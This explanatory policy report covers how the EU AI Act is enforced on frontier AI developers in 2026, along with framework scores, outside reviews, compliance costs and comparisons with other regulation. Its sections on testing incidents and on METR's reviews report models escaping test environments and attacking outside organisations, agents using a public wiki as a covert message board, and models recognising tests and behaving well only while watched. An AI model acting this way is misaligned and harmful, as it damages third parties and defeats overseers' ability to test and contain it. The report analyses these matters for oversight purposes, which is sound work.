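Companies that don't sign the code of practice have the same legal duties as those that do, and they can sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Who has signed matters more than how many, because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms that may never train such a model.

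### What company frameworks promise

Several developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, under commitments they made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, and these four groups have equal weight. On each criterion, a framework scores between 0% for no mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

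The last column below adds whether the company appeared on the Commission's list for the safety chapter in September 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Signed the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 16% | No |
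| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | Yes |

The median score is 18% for the seven signatories and 16% for the other five. With so few companies, that difference is not meaningful, and the scores cannot be used to measure the Code's effect because the study does not compare them over time. Mistral AI has no score because it had not published a framework, although it promised in Seoul to do so. As a signatory of the Code, it must give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, but it does not necessarily have to publish it.

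A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the overall median. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, which undermines the excuse that better commitments are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where the best commitments combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

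The companies scored lowest in the areas that matter most for the Code. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. None published estimates of the probability and severity of its risk scenarios. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers and a search for further risks, so frameworks like these would need substantial changes to meet it.

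Low scores do not prove that a company is careless. The study covers only published frameworks, so a company with strong unpublished practices can score badly and one that ignores its own promises can score well. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well with a capability threshold set so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and scoring required judgement, although two further researchers reviewed every score. SaferAI, where the study's researchers worked, also contributed to G42's framework, which came third.

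Stelling and colleagues rank Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes concrete threats, such as the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the higher score, 20% to Meta's 5%.

### Documents written with the law in mind

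Some companies have since produced documents that address the new rules. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code. Such a document shows that someone compared the company's practices with the Code, but not whether any practice changed as a result.

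In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The campaigner Nathan Calvin has criticised the new framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

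Legal penalties could encourage this kind of split. Under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will want the enforceable document to promise as little as the law allows. More ambitious promises then go into a policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Calvin objects that the new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is low enough.

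xAI's thresholds moved in the same direction. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. The safety chapter commits xAI to measurable tiers again, but it can set them in a document that only the AI Office reads.

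### A safety argument under outside review

Frameworks contain promises about future models, but an outsider has to examine a company's evidence to find out whether it can show that an existing model is safe. In 2026, METR examined the evidence for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers February to July. Anthropic publishes such reports under its own policy, so neither the report nor the reviews establish whether it meets the Code. But a model report under the Code has to contain the same kind of argument.

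Part of the report covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour has gone undetected. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm if something had gone wrong. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models might have more hidden ability, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

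Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

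So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. If good safeguards made the current models safe, the same safeguards might protect a more capable successor, but if the models are safe because their abilities are limited, the argument weakens with each improvement.

This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

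A second review, of models that speed up AI research, had much better access but a less open result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR relied on extensive confidential data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers, which is reasonable because faster competitors would add to the risk. But readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

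Outside review can still improve a company's case. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Outside reviewers are also getting more access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

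### Following the Code without proving safety

METR's criticism does not imply that Anthropic breached the Code. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, which are the best that exist. If these cannot rule out misalignment, a provider can use all of them, report the results honestly and still not know whether its model is safe.

A provider could run every test correctly and put a clean result in its model report even though the model sometimes acts harmfully, because the model may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 1% of real tasks but recognises 95% of test scenarios and behaves well in those. 1,000 tests would then reveal 0.5 harmful actions on average, instead of the roughly ten they would reveal if the model could not recognise tests, and the chance of revealing none would be 61%.

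The Code also lets providers estimate risk in words. Suppose a provider reports that a dangerous tendency is "unlikely" and that safeguards would "probably" stop the harm. One reader might take this to mean a 20% chance of the tendency and a 70% chance that the safeguards work, so the chance of harm is 6%. Another might assume 5% and 95%, which gives 0.25%. The report is consistent with both figures, although the first is 24 times the second. If the provider gave numbers, others could at least challenge its assumptions, although it might have little evidence for them.

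Even a sound safeguard can fail in operation. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. During those eleven months, a description of the safeguard would have overstated the protection it provided.

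The Code requires risk to be "acceptable" rather than requiring proof of safety, because nobody can prove that a system as complex as an advanced model is safe, and demanding proof would amount to banning every such model. But this leaves the provider judging its own evidence, as in the self-assessment of the ranking tool. The AI Office can disagree once it has the report, though the model may already be on sale by then.

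### Auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough outside check than the Code's, whose outside evaluators mainly test the model. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would be more likely to find a filter that had stopped working, because the fault would lie in the company's operations and might not appear in a test of the model.

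The proposal has four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because the technical methods do not exist.

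Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when one of them stopped being true, because a small change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days. The Code has a similar but weaker rule, which requires a model report to name the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would plausibly carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea. They also acknowledge the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Their proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

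Those remedies may soon matter outside the EU. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary agreement with the White House. The agreement has no force under the AI Act, but it brings outside auditors to Meta and Nvidia, neither of which has signed the Code.

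## How the AI Office has enforced the rules on general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to investigate and fine model developers, so outside scrutiny in the EU does not depend on developers agreeing to hire auditors. By 6 December it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, but had announced no fine and no formal finding that any of them broke the rules.

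### From a question to a fine

In their usual order, the Commission's powers are:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers from a provider.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Require measures (Article 93).** It can tell the provider to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk.
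4. **Restrict or recall the model (Article 93).** It can have the provider limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. **Fine the provider (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without the threat of a fine, the first step would depend entirely on the company's honesty.

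An evaluation could go further than METR's reviews of Anthropic, which depended on the company's consent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

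The Commission doesn't have to take the enforcement steps in order. In urgent cases, if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Before the Commission orders a measure, a provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

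### Staff and sources of information

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone at the Office working on AI safety. Either figure amounts to roughly one specialist for each company that received questions. Only a few of those companies have models with systemic risk, but they employ far more people to build and test their models than the Office employs to check them.

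The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask its provider to take measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

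The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for reporting problems. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on another company's model have their own channel, which the vendor of the ranking tool could use if its supplier withheld the documentation it needs.

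The whistleblower tool may prove the most important of the three for the most advanced models, because a failure inside a laboratory can stay hidden for months. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Cornelißen, researchers made the attack public only on 11 September.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency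 measures* (Borak, 2026).

Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. In the copyright and transparency requests, the Commission pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, described the safety questions on 9 October. As Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports, they cover three subjects:

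- **Containment:** whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **Outside evaluation:** whether and how independent experts test the models.
- **Monitoring of use:** how the provider follows what happens with a model after release.

The question on containment is the most revealing. Developers rely on containment mainly while they are still testing a model, so the question shows that the AI Office already considered some activity before release to be within its remit. But a written answer is weak evidence that containment works, because a company may sincerely believe its test environment is secure until a model escapes.

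Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies to receive requests for information from the AI Office. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) includes both. Cornelißen writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Both had received requests by October. According to Constantin, the Office had found that the documents they handed over voluntarily were insufficient.

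### The testing incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

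These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't tell how many similar incidents have gone unreported. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file one about RubyGems.

### Whether the Act applies to an escaped model

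Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering everything before any deployment, internal or external. Huxiu notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.

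On this basis, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy institute cep, concludes that the breach probably also falls outside the Act's reporting duty.

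The Commission defended its position by telling Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a narrower argument that an unnamed official gave Euronews. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model has escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

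The official's argument has little support in the text. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the activity came before release, with no exception for tests that go wrong. It does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary tests that a company arranges outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, which hardly describes a breakout. The Commission could reply that attacking another company is not "testing", so the exemption never covered it. Even then, the Commission would need a provision that brings an unreleased model under the Act.

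The argument about the model's whole life cycle is much better. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. A recital calls for measures throughout the life cycle, and the duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can arise before training ends. The Code's safety chapter also covers development before release. If the exemption put everything before release outside the Commission's oversight, much of this wording would be pointless.

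But Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. The Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. Probably the best reading of all these provisions is that companies may test freely, but a company that releases a model must be able to show that it managed the risks of developing it. After release, the AI Office could ask what the provider learned from an escape and what it changed as a result. On this reading, a company that scrapped the escaped model and released nothing built from it would not be accountable for the escape under Article 55.

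Whether the exemption for testing before release applies depends on which models escaped. cep describes the OpenAI model as unreleased, while Stan reports that two models were involved and that one was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would not cover it. It might not cover an unreleased version built on a model already on sale either, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

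OpenAI could also object to a fine because the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face both took place before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine took effect. The duties on providers had already applied for a year by then. A failure to report that continued after 2 August might be easier to penalise than the breach itself.

### Duties that start at release

The 2026 incidents show that an AI model with access to tools and a network can harm outsiders before it goes on sale. For other products, safety law can usually start to apply at the point of sale, because testing a prototype rarely endangers outsiders. A prototype boiler, for example, might injure the engineers who test it, but it won't damage buildings beyond the factory.

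The narrow reading also gives developers a reason to keep their most capable models in-house for longer, since the duties would start only at release. The powers to restrict and recall models, two of the Commission's strongest, are of little use against a model still in testing because it is not yet on the market. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Yet even he refers to recalling models "placed on the EU market".

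Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a related weakness, which is that a provider can shut down the model that caused an incident and continue with another. He suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting models off from the internet until the provider has fixed the problem. This would do more to prevent another escape than withdrawing a product.

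Legislators could instead attach some duties to training. Huxiu cites Illinois, where development can trigger the state's AI safety law, and California, which counts further training towards its compute threshold. In both states, though, the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. Removing the EU's research exemption would burden universities and small companies whose experiments are harmless, so a duty to contain models and report escapes could apply only above the compute threshold.

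The Commission maintains that it already has "everything in place". Other laws apply in the meantime, and Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with them. In California, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case meritless. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel notes that under EU product liability law, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that should be enough, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it. A court can examine that only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas Article 55 is supposed to make companies act earlier.

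### The record in December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can recall models "in extreme cases" |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| November | News of further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
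| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both could open in December or January |

The November questions were more pointed than the first ones. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

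The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and is assessing the replies. Opening formal proceedings would escalate the matter, but would not be a finding that either company broke the law. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, which lets the AI Office demand access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but that testing was not an exercise of this power.

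Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They call for evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed, and for the capacity to check what providers claim about their compute and test results. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence of how strict it will be. The letter's point about checking claims is harder to answer, because the Office can punish a false reply only if it can detect it.

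If the Commission fines either company over an escape, the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The courts would then have to decide how far the exemption in Article 2(8) reaches, a question that a request for information cannot settle.

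## What organisations have changed, what it costs and whether systems become safer

Model developers now have to answer the AI Office's questions, but no authority can yet demand a technical file from the vendor of a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool. Most evidence on how companies are preparing for the high-risk requirements therefore comes from small surveys, interviews and trials of compliance tools.

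### What development teams do now

For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, most of them in Germany, and then surveyed 15 people online in early 2026. The respondents included project managers, requirements engineers and machine-learning engineers. Eleven were working on projects that the Act affects, and five worked in high-risk settings.

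Fourteen of the 15 respondents rated the Act as at least "rather important", but only one said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis, and six mentioned using AI in a controlled environment with set prompts, policies and an audit trail. Nobody had automated evidence collection or built compliance checks into the software that tests and releases new versions. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their legal duties under the GDPR and the AI Act combined.

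Some respondents lacked time because they had products to deliver. Data was another obstacle. Nine respondents named cost and effort, seven named poor labels and seven named too little data on subgroups. A recruitment vendor has this last problem if its test data includes too few disabled applicants.

Seven out of 15 is 47%, but even in a random sample the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 73%. This sample was not random. Lai and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists and social media, so they probably reached organisations already interested in the Act. The survey is good evidence that some interested organisations still work by checklist, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies do.

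Schrader and colleagues looked at teams that release software every two or three weeks. They condensed the Act into 12 working practices, which 11 practitioners rated from 1 to 5 for relevance and feasibility and then discussed in interviews in late 2025. Regular human review of AI output scored highest, with a median of 5 on both. Two practices had a median of only 3 for feasibility: documenting how AI had influenced a piece of work, and discussing regulatory changes in the meetings where a team reviews its working methods.

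The practitioners were thus most comfortable with practices that good teams already follow, and least comfortable with new paperwork. But two pointed out that developing an AI system is different from using AI to develop software. A team that writes payroll software with a coding assistant is not building a high-risk system, and Articles 11 and 13 don't require it to document the assistant's influence. Some of the resistance may therefore be to a duty that the Act doesn't impose on such a team.

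Schrader and colleagues also cite two industrial case studies. At Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, researchers described an extra layer of completion criteria, based on the Act, for machine-learning projects. In three other German organisations, regulatory pressure led to internal policies, but staff bypassed them to keep up their pace, so the existence of a policy doesn't show that practice has changed.

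Interview findings from larger organisations are also mixed. One participant in *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) said that their organisation was changing its operating model because of the Act, while another was not aware that anyone had considered it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) includes two data scientists at large banks whose main job is monitoring or validating models for compliance. Banks have long had to follow other rules, so those jobs can't be attributed to the Act. According to Lai and colleagues' summary of the interview study of 23 organisations on AI standards, the main obstacles were tight deadlines, high costs, overlapping laws and uneven access to the standards committees. Interviews like these can reveal new processes but can't establish whether any system became more accurate or fairer.

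### A tool that drafts the requirements

Free online checkers often just repeat the legal duty. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested a more ambitious tool called TERE4AI, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about it, each with a supporting quotation.
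2. A person can correct those facts.
3. A fixed script uses them to determine the system's risk category.
4. The language model writes requirements for that system, citing the relevant parts of the Act, and a second model checks them.

In a trial on two open-source systems, the method produced 126 requirements for a tool that ranks CVs and 124 for one that outlines organs and tissue in medical scans. Five AI ethics experts then rated a random sample of 37 requirements covering Articles 9 to 15. A majority judged all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear and 36 specific to the system.

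These scores are encouraging, but the test was lenient. The experts compared each requirement with the passages it cited, so requirements the tool missed could not lower the score. None of the experts was a lawyer. The researchers did not compare the tool with a simpler method, such as giving an ordinary chatbot the text of the Act. The second model predicted the experts' majority verdicts no better than a program that approved everything.

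The tool also reads only documentation, not code, and the documents for the CV tool left 38 of 44 relevant facts unknown. If a vendor's documentation doesn't mention career breaks, the vendor can't expect the tool to discover that they lower the score. Some experts noted that certain requirements didn't specify how much the developer had to do or how anyone would verify it. That vagueness comes partly from the Act, and a drafting tool can't remove it without making up a threshold.

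A small vendor could still use the output as a first list, but a team that spends ten hours a month on compliance would need more than a year to check all 126 requirements at one hour each.

### What compliance costs

No provider has completed a conformity assessment under high-risk duties that bind it, so every estimate of the full cost is a forecast. The main ones appear in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to delay those duties and restates figures from the original impact assessment:

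| What the estimate covers | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of all providers of high-risk systems | At most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification | Harmonised standards are available |
| Extra cost if standards are missing | €68–204 million a year | Costs rise by 34% |
| Documentation and information for one high-risk system | About €8,000 | An average for all such systems |
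| The original AI literacy duty | €223 million a year | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies |
| Registering an exempt system | €100 | 2.5 hours of work at €40 an hour |

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to apply parts of the Act early. The survey had 44 responses in all. On this question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50–80% and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% could not say. The 34% is an average that counts the top group at 80%, the next two groups at their midpoints and those who could not say at zero. If the last group is left out, the average is 57% and the extra cost is €113–340 million a year.

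Another calculation in the document doesn't follow from its own assumptions. The Commission estimates that 1,250 mid-sized companies would benefit from simpler documentation. It assumes that there are 38,000 such companies, that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of those developers have a high-risk system. Those assumptions give about 520 companies. The error affects only a small part of the total, but it is a reason to treat these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

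The same method gives about 7,400 companies with ten or more employees that provide high-risk systems. Dividing the overall cost of €200–600 million among them gives roughly €27,000 to €81,000 per company per year. As a rough independent comparison, nearly half the respondents to the survey by Lai and colleagues spent less than ten hours a month, which would cost €4,800 a year at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour.

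These amounts differ because the larger one is a forecast of the cost of everything a provider will have to do once the duties apply, including tests and verification, while the smaller one covers only the hours a respondent now spends mapping and checking legal duties. Most respondents also didn't work in high-risk settings. Companies may also disagree about what to count. For example, testing a tool on scanned CVs is not a cost of the Act if the vendor would have done it anyway.

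In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission expected the amendment to save €297–433 million a year, more than half of it from removing the AI literacy duty on companies. The legislators softened the duty instead and kept the registration of exempt systems, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The European Commission acknowledges that compliance is a heavier burden for small firms relative to their size. A written quality system or a set of bias tests costs much the same whether the vendor has five customers or 500. If compliance cost €50,000 a year, it would take 5% of a €1 million turnover and 0.005% of a €1 billion turnover, though the larger company would probably have more systems to assess.

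Uncertainty about the rules may be a bigger problem for smaller companies than money. When the European Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% named access to standards, guidance or tools, and 12% named limited resources. Clear examples of what counts as enough testing might therefore help a ten-person vendor more than a shorter form.

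### Products kept off the market

In the best-known case of a company holding back a product, Meta decided not to release an advanced AI model in the EU. Tao and colleagues report that Meta cited regulatory uncertainty, and they describe the European policy environment as shaped by the AI Act. This is weak evidence about the Act, because the uncertainty could concern data protection law, and a company has an interest in blaming regulation for a commercial choice.

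Even a clear case would not show whether people became safer, because that depends on what replaces the product. The recruiters, for example, might use a chatbot instead.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

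The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

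The results were hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If all of these applicants had belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range might have been below 0.8. The share was 28% under the more realistic assumption that they resembled the other applicants. An employer could also rely on pooled data that included little or nothing from its own hiring. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator.

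The impact ratio can mislead even when the data are complete. In the earlier example with 2,000 women and 8,000 men, the ranking tool missed qualified women and qualified men equally often, yet the men's impact ratio would be only 0.56.

NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that researchers at Cornell University found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tool is not covered. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools, even though the city had brought no enforcement action.

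In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years. It has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

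None of this measures discrimination before and after the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that researchers can't know whether the law reduces it. Comparing successive audits of the same tool might have helped, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Missing version numbers also made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed.

The EU could easily run into two of New York's problems, a lack of complaints and companies deciding for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The AI Act at least requires providers to register exempt tools.

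The AI Act is much broader in other respects. It binds the vendor, who can change the tool, and requires the vendor to take appropriate measures against bias as well as measure it. But New York publishes its audits, and this allowed outsiders to discover that many were poor. Authorities will be able to request the technical files under the AI Act, but independent researchers won't be able to check them in the same way.

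### Medical-device certification

EU medical-device law resembles the AI Act more closely, as both use risk classes, quality systems, technical files, notified bodies and CE marks. The device law's best-known failure came to light in 2010, when French authorities found that the manufacturer PIP had been filling CE-marked breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but PIP hid the unapproved material before inspections it knew were coming.

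The EU responded with a stricter regulation, which has applied since 2021 and requires unannounced audits and better clinical evidence. Notified bodies could not process all the certificates in time. In 2023 legislators extended the transition for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because hospitals risked losing products they needed.

Both episodes are relevant to AI, because an assessor who examines procedures and documents can miss what a company actually ships, and a stricter check needs enough assessors. Vendors of face-matching software could face a shortage of assessors in December 2027. The comparison fits recruitment tools less well, because no notified body assesses them and a wrongly rejected applicant is much harder to notice than a ruptured implant.

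These episodes don't show whether certification makes devices safer overall, because its failures are far more visible than its successes. No scandal occurs when a manufacturer fixes or abandons a device because it would have failed the assessment.

### Does compliance displace safety work?

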